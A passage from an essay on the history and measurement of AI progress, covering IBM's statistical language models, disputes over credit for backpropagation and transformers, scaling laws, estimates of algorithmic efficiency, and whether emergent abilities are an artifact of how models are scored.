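| Training deep networks on human ratings | 2017 | 5 | ChatGPT |
| Generative pre-training of a transformer | 2018 | 4 | ChatGPT |
| Tasks set by examples in the prompt, at large scale | 2020 | 2 | ChatGPT |
| Text encoder trained on captioned pictures (CLIP) | 2021 | 1 | Stable Diffusion |
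| Diffusion on compressed pictures | 2021 | 1 | Stable Diffusion |

The idea of predicting the next symbol, the practice of generating from those predictions, and the basic machinery of neural learning were decades old. Everything that lets a model handle a long text or a detailed picture was under ten years old. Neither system uses the LSTM or the Boltzmann machine, though both were important earlier steps and the LSTM's additive memory anticipates the residual connection. Timelines that include them are tracking influence, which is harder to date than a component.

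The ages also depend on how finely one divides the technology. The transformer was five years old in 2022 if it counts as a single part. If it is split up, its attention, residual connections and layer normalisation were six to eight years old, and only the removal of recurrence was new in 2017. Dividing it further, down to operations such as matrix multiplication, would make the parts much older.

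The end point is also a choice. Google rebuilt its translation service around LSTMs with attention in 2016, and hundreds of millions of people used it. If we count that as mass use, attention reached it two years after appearing in a preprint, while the LSTM took 19 years.

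## Historians' evidence on whether the line is continuous

A history that starts with ChatGPT and dates each part by its origin omits failed approaches, which left nothing in the systems of 2022, and the long periods when an idea that later succeeded had almost no supporters. The result looks like steady progress from Markov to OpenAI. In *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, Steels, Dooms and van Trijp (2026) reject this kind of account and describe interconnected lines of research in which ideas change, recombine and sometimes fade from view.

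Shannon's statistical treatment of language fell out of favor for a time. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech-recognition group, describes the decline. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model could not tell a grammatical sentence that nobody had ever said from an ungrammatical one, since both would be equally remote from English. Later work showed that this fails as a general objection, but it persuaded people at the time. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, convinced the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce published a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and most American companies and universities either left the subject or kept to very limited versions of it. By 1972, in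 Liberman's words, the information-theory bandwagon was "lying forgotten in a ditch". A list that goes from Shannon in 1948 to IBM's blended word tables in 1980 omits this decline.

### IBM's speech group and its search for text

*Divination Engines* (2026), by the Stanford communication scholar Xiaochang Li, is largely about how statistical prediction came back. According to Green's (2026) review in the *International Journal of Communication*, Li describes two programmes that started around 1971 in relative isolation. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), funded speech systems that relied on explicit rules about word structure, grammar and meaning. IBM's Continuous Speech Recognition group treated recognition as a search for patterns in large collections of speech and text.

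IBM's main tool was the hidden Markov model. It assumes that a process moves through a chain of states that nobody can observe, and that each state gives off a signal that people can observe. For a spoken word, the hidden states are stages of its pronunciation and the signal is the sound, which IBM's early system recorded as one of 200 symbols every hundredth of a second. Training estimates how likely each state is to follow another and how likely each symbol is in each state. The recogniser then picks the word sequence W that best accounts for the sound A:

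best W = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability of the sound if the speaker said W, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W. "There" and "their" sound the same, so only the second factor can separate them. Jelinek (2009) reports in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM coined the term "language model" for the second factor, and also coined "perplexity". The formula requires no theory of how speech or grammar works, and Li regards doing without an explanation as the real break with earlier research.

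IBM funded speech recognition research in 1972, when nearly everyone else had given up on it. Jelinek says the company feared that computers would soon be powerful enough for every existing need and its business would dry up, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing. Building on this commercial motive, Li argues that IBM's methods "were adopted before there was the data to implement them" and then helped to create the demand for it. In the usual account, the internet produced masses of text first, and methods that needed large amounts of data followed.

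The group's own recollections support Li. In the talk *Twenty Years of Bitext*, former members Brown and Mercer (2013) describe looking for ordinary English text with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, as did the Voice of America's broadcasts in Basic English, which supposedly had 850. The group hired typists to copy out children's books, got about a million words, and had to drop those too. It finally found 1.5 million suitable words in patents on laser technology. Years later it obtained about 100 million words from witness depositions, which IBM had paid hundreds of keypunch operators to type up while defending itself against a federal antitrust suit. That is roughly seven times as much text as Bengio's group used for its news model in 2003.

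Li concludes in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the rise of data-driven methods was "neither natural nor inevitable". The deposition story makes this plausible, since it depended on a lawsuit that no rival could have planned. But Jelinek also says that the best system in ARPA's rule-based programme was Dragon, which James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, had built with hidden Markov models. Two groups arrived at the same method within a few years, which suggests that something besides IBM's unusual position favoured it.

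### Candide and the shared tests

In the late 1980s the IBM group applied the same formula to translation. They treated a French sentence F as a garbled version of an English sentence E, and looked for the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). They trained the system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. None of the researchers spoke French when they started. They later took a two-week course, read Voltaire's *Candide* and named the system after it. The early version took ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence.

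A reviewer for the 1988 COLING conference on computational linguistics wrote that the field had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Li attributes the hostility to a difference between translation and speech recognition. Speech recognition had what Li's book calls an "alibi of acoustics", because people could regard it as signal processing, which needed no linguistics. Translation was supposed to depend on meaning, so a statistical system that worked at all was an intrusion.

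Li and Liberman both credit a way of running research with changing computational linguists' minds. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, had every funded group work on the same task with the same training and test material, and scored the results automatically. Liberman says this made it easy for newcomers to join, and that steady small gains justified steady funding for decades without a hit product. DARPA's joint workshops for speech and language researchers, held from 1989 to 1994, spread the practice from speech to language research. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls being sure in 1984 that Jelinek's approach could not be useful. He says such meetings gradually changed his mind about five years later.

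Li adds that statistical systems succeeded partly because this scheme could test them more effectively than other kinds. If so, their success in the 1990s is weaker evidence of technical superiority than it seems. It is hard to know which systems would have succeeded under a different scheme, though this work did eventually produce translation programs that people used.

Li also draws a sharper contrast between knowledge and statistics than the researchers themselves remember. Brown and Mercer say they had nothing against linguistics but didn't know any. By the early 1990s Candide included the forms of 12,000 French verbs, bilingual dictionaries and rules for rearranging questions. Jelinek's group was "sure" that grammar would improve on its crude three-word model, and in 1987 it commissioned a large set of hand-parsed sentences to learn from.

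Most of this testimony comes from people whose approach prevailed, and their accounts sometimes conflict. Jelinek presents the 1988 review as a rejection, while Brown and Mercer say the conference accepted the paper anyway. Jelinek traces the translation project to after-lunch walks with Mercer, but Brown remembers the group working on it without Jelinek's knowledge while he was on summer holiday. Neither discrepancy affects the main dates, but people tend to embellish origin stories when they tell them decades later.

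Predicting words from large amounts of text continued from IBM to ChatGPT, as did the use of shared tests, but much of the underlying technique changed. Brown and Mercer had expected progress to come from decision trees, which pick out the most informative parts of the preceding text, and were surprised in 2013 by how little the field used them. They also doubted that brute-force counting over 20 words would ever work well. Neural networks then replaced the counting models altogether.

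### A long history of the name

The historian Thomas Haigh makes a different case against continuity. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he treats "artificial intelligence" as a brand that people have attached to one technology after another. The comparison below follows his but leaves out some rows.

| Twentieth-century AI | Twenty-first-century AI |
|---|---|
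| Hugely hyped | Spectacularly hyped |
| Needs the fastest computers | Needs the fastest computers |
| Loose connection to human cognition | Loose connection to human cognition |
| Mostly academic, with government money | Mostly commercial, with investors' money |
| Searches through possible solutions | Makes statistical predictions |
| Humans formulate the rules | The system trains itself on masses of data |
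| Knowledge coded explicitly | Knowledge spread over connection weights |
| Rarely applied outside the laboratory | Widely applied on big technology platforms |

The rows that match concern publicity, hardware and a loose claim to resemble the mind. Every row about how the systems work is different.

John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. In the talk slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh quotes McCarthy's later admission that he chose the name partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication led by Norbert Wiener. Haigh argues that whether work then counted as AI depended more on the people, institutions and funders involved than on its technical content. From the 1970s to the 1990s the label narrowed to programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and neural network researchers called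 their work pattern recognition or machine learning. In the 2010s neural networks began to work well, and the name AI shifted to them.

Nokia began as a paper mill in 1865, but that does not make the mobile phone a nineteenth-century invention. A timeline that runs from Dartmouth through the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s to ChatGPT makes the same mistake, because expert systems contributed almost nothing to ChatGPT's design. The timeline also leaves out work that did contribute, such as Shannon's experiments with generated English. He ran these years before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, although he was later a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, as Bender (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence*.

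Haigh's table exaggerates the technical break in one respect. It compares what the label "AI" covered in each period, which excludes the neural networks of the 1980s. The Boltzmann machine and backpropagation already existed then, in other departments and under other names. Haigh also notes in his *AI History Project* that AI had its own courses, journals and conferences from the 1960s, despite "very little technical continuity" in what it covered.

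Other historians find continuity in the thinking behind AI rather than in its methods. *An introduction to the history of AI*, in *BJHS Themes*, grants that symbolic programs, expert systems and machine learning appear to have very little in common, but argues that managerial, military and industrial ways of thinking run through all of them. It places AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s. This may well explain why institutions want such systems, but it cannot show when a particular method began, because the same ways of thinking would run through almost any technology for organising people.

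### Who gets the credit, and for which year

Jürgen Schmidhuber, the co-inventor of the LSTM, has campaigned for years to have deep learning dated earlier. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) makes this case in 97 pages with more than 600 references. Schmidhuber agrees with Haigh that modern neural networks are closer to cybernetics than to what was traditionally called AI. His larger purpose is to assign credit, and the year given in a timeline often depends on who gets the credit.

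Researchers had derived the basics of backpropagation in the early 1960s and had it running on computers by 1970, according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), although it is usually dated to the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. Counted from 1970, it was 52 years old in 2022, rather than 36. When Schmidhuber objected to a prize citation that credited Hinton with the invention, Hinton agreed that this was "completely wrong". He replied that Rumelhart had reinvented the method without knowing the earlier work, and that he himself claimed to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular. Schmidhuber had written in 2015 that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising. The two men largely agree on the facts but are dating different events.

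The argument over the transformer is more technical. Analytics India Magazine quotes Schmidhuber's complaint that Ashish Vaswani, the lead author of the 2017 paper, did not mention a design from the early 1990s that amounts to a transformer with "linearized self-attention". The equivalence is real. If q is one word's query and the k's and v's are the other words' keys and values, attention without the softmax step gives

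Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q

The sum in brackets on the right is a table of numbers that a network can build up one word at a time, and Schmidhuber's 1991 network changed its own connection weights in this way. The 2017 transformer uses softmax, which makes the rearrangement impossible, so the 1991 system anticipated a simplified relative of the transformer. Whether the idea dates from 1991 or 2017 depends on how much one thinks softmax matters.

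Schmidhuber has made similar claims about GANs, and in 2016 he interrupted a conference session by Ian Goodfellow to press them. Analytics India Magazine reports that most researchers sided with Goodfellow, reasoning that having had an idea does not earn someone credit for other people's work decades later. In the subtitle of a 2026 reply, *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier takes a middle position, proposing to revisit 1991 "without erasing the decades that made it scale". The dispute came up again when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, saw it as a sign of a deeper problem with how society rewards innovation. Hinton described the prize as recognition of a large community, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*. It is harder to credit a community in a timeline,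 which needs one name and one year per row.

### Three tests of ancestry

Earlier work needs more than similarity to count as an ancestor of a later system. It helps to ask whether the two had the same training objective, whether later builders demonstrably used the earlier work, and whether they would have taken longer without it. The 1970 version of backpropagation shows why the second question matters. It has priority over the 1986 paper, but Hinton says that he and his co-authors did not know the history, so on his account it was not a source for them. Schmidhuber's complaint that Vaswani failed to mention the 1991 work likewise supports a claim to priority, but if anything it counts against direct descent.

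The question about delay is the hardest to answer because nobody can rerun history. The best available evidence is independent reinvention. If someone else reached the same result without the earlier work, the absence of that work would probably have caused little delay.

| | Same training objective | Documented use | Delay if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1948 | Yes, in effect | Yes, at IBM | Likely for the theory, little for the samples |
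| ELIZA, 1966 | No | Not in the models | None for the models |
| IBM group, from 1972 | Yes | Yes, in Montreal | Likely for translation and shared data |

Shannon had no training procedure, but counting minimises the same error as training does. Suppose "cat" follows "the" five times in 100. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.05 has a total error of 19.9 when it predicts, each time, whether "cat" comes next. At 0.02 or 0.10 the total is about 21.5. The counted frequency always gives the lowest error on the text it came from, so a table of counts and GPT-3 are different solutions to the same problem. There is also solid evidence that later researchers used Shannon's work. Jelinek studied information theory at MIT while Shannon was on the faculty, and both he and his colleague Lalit Bahl wrote doctoral theses in the subject. Without Shannon's theory, they would not have had the education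 that led them to their formula. The loss of his samples of generated English would have mattered much less, because William Bennett's 1976 textbook produced the same kind of samples on a computer without citing him.

IBM's group meets the objective test directly, since it judged its language models by how well they predicted text. It also produced a text generator by accident. When a colleague typed gibberish into a typing corrector the group had built on the parliamentary text, it produced "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting". Bengio's group in Montreal later measured its neural model in IBM's unit, perplexity, compared it with IBM's blended trigrams, and got its best results by mixing the two. The evidence on delay is more divided. The Bakers' Dragon suggests that hidden Markov models would have been used in speech recognition without IBM. Statistical translation had been dormant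 for almost 40 years when IBM revived it, and much of the early shared data also came from IBM, so both would probably have been delayed without it. But neural next-word prediction had a separate origin in Elman's cognitive science, and it might have arrived at about the same time, though researchers would have had less to compare it against.

ELIZA was not trained, so it had no training objective. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge calling it the "direct ancestor" of the internet chatbot. That description fits the scripted chatbots Wooldridge had in mind, which also matched keywords. ChatGPT shares only the typed conversation format with them, and Alan Turing had already proposed that format in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. Every step in the training of GPT-3 would have been the same without ELIZA.

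## Experiments that separate old methods from new computing power

If many of the ideas behind generative AI are decades old, they might have worked decades ago with enough data and faster computers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested a similar question in 2020 using SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran new solvers on twenty-year-old hardware and old solvers on new hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Better methods and better hardware had therefore contributed about equally to progress in SAT solving over those twenty years.

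Nobody can run the full experiment for language models. The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, or six calculations for each of the model's N weights on each of the D word-pieces in its training text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion word-pieces, this is about 3 × 10²³ calculations. A computer doing a billion calculations a second, which was fast for a home machine in 1999, would have needed ten million years. Researchers have instead used partial designs, such as running old methods on new machines or fitting statistics to the historical record.

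### A 1989 network on a modern computer

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt it from the published description in 2022. Training ran about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. Karpathy then kept the network the same size but modernised its training, including the measure of error, the rule for adjusting the weights and the safeguards against memorising the examples. Ho and colleagues report that these changes cut the error rate by 60%.

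So a 1989 network could have done much better at the time if anyone had known how to train it. But finding better methods depends partly on hardware, because researchers discover training tricks largely by trial and error, and someone who can repeat a run 3,000 times as often will find them sooner. The network could also only recognise digits, not generate anything, so it is indirect evidence about generative models.

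### What ten times the compute buys

For language models, the best evidence on computing power comes from training the same design at many sizes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI with transformers that had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When they divided the compute sensibly between a larger model and more training, the prediction error L followed a power law, a formula in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another:

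L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and the vocabulary. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so an error of 3.0 falls to 2.67 and the perplexity falls from about 20 to about 14.5. Halving the error takes 2²⁰ (roughly a million) times the compute.

The improvement was small for the resources required, but it was predictable. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the error by only a few percent. A company could therefore estimate a large model's error before paying to train it, and OpenAI published GPT-3 a few months later. However, the formula predicts error on text, not which tasks a model with that error will be able to do. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, also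 warns that the slope differs between settings, and therefore treats the law as a local description of the data rather than a theorem.

Kaplan's formula also cannot hold forever, because it lets the error fall towards zero, and real text is never perfectly predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor, E:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

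The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and found that the model and the text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion word-pieces of text, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion word-pieces. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

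Later work traced the disagreement to mundane causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) simulated data from Hoffmann's formula, left out the weights that store word vectors, as Kaplan's group had, and kept to Kaplan's small model sizes. The result was close to Kaplan's recommendation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the Hoffmann group's data from a published chart and found that the group had also made a mistake, because its fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the floor is 1.82 and Chinchilla's error is about 1.97. Using ten times Chinchilla's compute, split equally, would lower the error to about 1.92, a reduction of less than 3% in the total but a third in the part that training can still remove.

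Chinchilla shows how a model can improve without a new component. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. This counts here as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although it came from dividing the same compute budget differently between model size and training text.

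### The average rate of improvement

Ho's group estimates that training compute grew around a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, would give only a factor of 32 over ten years. Most of the rest came from developers using more chips for longer, and from chips better suited to neural networks. The growth has continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, and that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ calculations. Datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

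To find out how much methods had improved at the same time, Ho's group collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including their sizes, amounts of training text, publication dates and scores on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula that treats a later model as if it had more weights and more training text than it really has, by a factor that grows exponentially with its publication date. The growth rate that best fits the scores is their estimate of how fast methods improved.

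By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compounded over nine years, that interval corresponds to a gain of anywhere from 190-fold to 17-million-fold. The group extrapolates a gain of about 22,000-fold but notes that no comparison in its data directly shows one that large. It attributes 60–95% of the improvement in scores to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to better methods.

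The formula assumes that methods improve steadily over time, so it cannot be used as evidence that they did. The group did test for a sudden change by letting the rate of improvement shift in a chosen year, from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster after every cut-off, but the difference was pronounced only for the one at the start of 2017, and earlier data are sparse. Anson Ho later raised another problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 2024 paper treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill had argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated, and Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

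### A few changes that gained value with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. For most components, the compute needed less than doubled. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The measured improvement was 7.9-fold, because some gains overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the group's estimate stayed below 100-fold.

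They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's error above the floor fell as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067, so the transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget. Each tenfold increase in an LSTM's compute nearly doubles the ratio of that compute to what a transformer needs for the same error. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A transformer with the post-2017 components removed had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those components did little to change how performance scales.

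Gundlach's group extended the lines to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² calculations:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute | Does the saving grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | Yes, for large models |
| Other changes counted | 2.6-fold | Little or not at all |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | |

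On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. The remaining difference from 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody counted. Gundlach examines the second possibility in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, using a public contest in which entrants train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed error as fast as possible. The contest documents each improvement, but its model is too small to capture gains that appear only at scale.

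The 3,360 figure is shaky because the largest transformer in these experiments had only about 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the lines fixed to a measured point. In his review, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and would like to see the experiment repeated with more compute. Gundlach's group also concedes that there is little literature on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that small refinements add up to little at small scale is much firmer, since the group measured it directly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise reports that the scale-independent part of efficiency progress is much lower than the other measures it pools.

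Ho's group models efficiency as a function of time, while Gundlach's group models it largely as a function of compute. Compute increased over time between 2012 and 2023, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which model is right. If Gundlach's group is right, the smooth curve of "algorithmic progress" reflects one large invention in 2017, the transformer, and a correction in 2022, both of which became more valuable each year because companies kept buying more chips. The transformer would then be a fairly abrupt change in method whose benefits grew gradually. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would keep doubling about every eight months under Ho's 2024 model, while under Gundlach's account most of the measured gains would stop until someone found another method like the transformer.

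Even the rate of progress depends on the baseline for comparison. Gundlach's group considers a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word-piece. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

### Better text and the work of 2026

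The gains that Ho's group called algorithmic progress also include better training text, because their method cannot separate the two. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, came closer than anyone else to the SAT experiment for language models. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on every combination of recipe and text. At 10¹⁹ calculations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

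The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Most later collections also came from the web, but their makers had far more pages to choose from and better ways of choosing, including programs that predict which pages will help a model learn. Some of the progress therefore came from sorting existing material. Patel and Han warn that selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text. They also think the main contribution of new recipes was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, an effect their small runs could not measure. And because the comparison starts in 2019, every model in the grid uses the transformer.

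In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period. Compute mattered less below the frontier, where the amount the main developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. The frontier comparison starts from Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4 was already out. The nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute from the first model to the last therefore overstates how fast the industry's real frontier moved.

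Other estimates for recent years are far higher than Ho's. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the least compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This figure includes training after the initial next-word stage, and it measures how little compute developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached. That is easier than reaching it first, for instance because a small model can learn from the output of a large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a related problem with three well-known estimates, which all give a halving time of six to eight months. Two concern training and the third concerns running a model, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Ho's best guess in 2026 was a factor of ten a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

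### Old methods at full scale

These studies all measure how far newer methods have improved on older ones. A more direct test is to give an old method today's resources. *Infini-gram* (2024) did this for Shannon's approach of counting word sequences, using a trillion word-pieces of text. It looks for the longest stretch of the preceding text that occurs anywhere in its collection, with no length fixed in advance, and counts what came next.

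The result, based on an idea from 1948, was a useful supplement for studying human-written and machine-written text and for improving the predictions of neural models, but it did not make neural networks unnecessary. A similar test had in effect already taken place by 2006, when Google announced counts of five-word sequences from about a trillion words of web text. At least one company therefore had that much text sixteen years before ChatGPT, and using it with counting models led to better translation and speech recognition rather than to a chatbot.

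LSTMs do much better in such tests. Kaplan's group found in 2020 that they predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, and fell behind only further on, where memory matters more. In 2024 a group led by Sepp Hochreiter, the LSTM's co-inventor, introduced a successor, xLSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers across models of 80 million to 7 billion weights, trained on up to 2 trillion word-pieces of text. The xLSTM consistently reached a lower error for the same compute. Hochreiter co-wrote the paper and has a stake in the result.

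This does not contradict Gundlach's finding, because Gundlach's group tested a different network, a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. The xLSTM has a much larger memory and new gates, and one of its two versions can process a whole training text in parallel, as a transformer does. Its designers had also seen seven years of transformer research. The experiment therefore shows that a recurrent network can compete at scale, and that the transformer was probably not the only possible route to today's models. It does not show that more computing power and training text would have been enough to turn the 1997 LSTM into GPT-3.

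### What earlier researchers could have known

If Bengio's group in Montreal had had the transformer in 2003, it would have built a better language model, but nothing resembling GPT-3. By the usual formula, training the group's largest model took roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations. Gundlach's measurements suggest that, at that scale, using a transformer instead of an LSTM would have helped about as much as having twelve times the compute. GPT-3 used about 60 million times as much compute as the Montreal model.

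Researchers with less computing power might not have recognised the value of a method that improves with scale, because it looks modest on a small machine. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a careful researcher with a small budget could have tested both and picked the wrong one. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. More computing power therefore helped researchers both run the methods and find out which were worth funding.

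Reruns of old methods remove this second difficulty. Karpathy chose a network that later became famous, and Hochreiter's group returned to the most successful recurrent design of its time. Few people spend large sums retraining unsuccessful methods. A fairer test would train a sample of the approaches that researchers considered promising in 1995, all at modern scale. Most of the money would go to approaches that failed, and nobody in 1995 could have predicted which ones those would be.

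## Measurements of whether capability rose steadily or in jumps

### The size of a jump in years

Calling a rise in scores a jump requires a rule, and the research group AI Impacts worked one out for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which a result came early:

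discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

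AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one equal to a century or more. Many of these jumps rest on patchy early data. Grace (2020) counts only ten events that produced robust jumps of a century or more, and another five that produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally.

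Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps, raising the energy released per kilogram of explosive by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak. Whether a technology arrived suddenly therefore depends on the measure used and on the shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially (by a constant percentage each year), but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth rate had itself been rising along a hyperbolic curve.

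Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years. The strength of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without such a jump. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many histories treat as a breakthrough, did not produce one in its competition's error rate either, but only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

AI Impacts also recorded changes in the rate of progress, which are different from jumps. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the time of the first jet-propelled car, when they began to rise by 164 miles per hour a year. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. A change in rate may look small in the year it happens, but after twenty years it may matter far more than a jump.

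### Emergent abilities and the ten-token answer

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, plotted test scores against training compute instead of time. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The finding worried people because a dangerous ability might appear the same way, without being predictable from scaling laws.

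In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in response that the scoring created the jump. Many of the tests gave credit only for a fully correct answer. If an answer has ten tokens (words or word-pieces) and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

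| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Answers right in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.15 from each row to the next, and the number of wrong tokens falls just as evenly. The share of fully correct answers barely changes at first, then jumps from about 11% to 60% in the last step. Small tests make the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

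When the Stanford group rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the abrupt rise became gradual. When tested on more questions, the small models did better than chance. The group also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 language tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a multiple-choice answer full marks or none. The group could also produce apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

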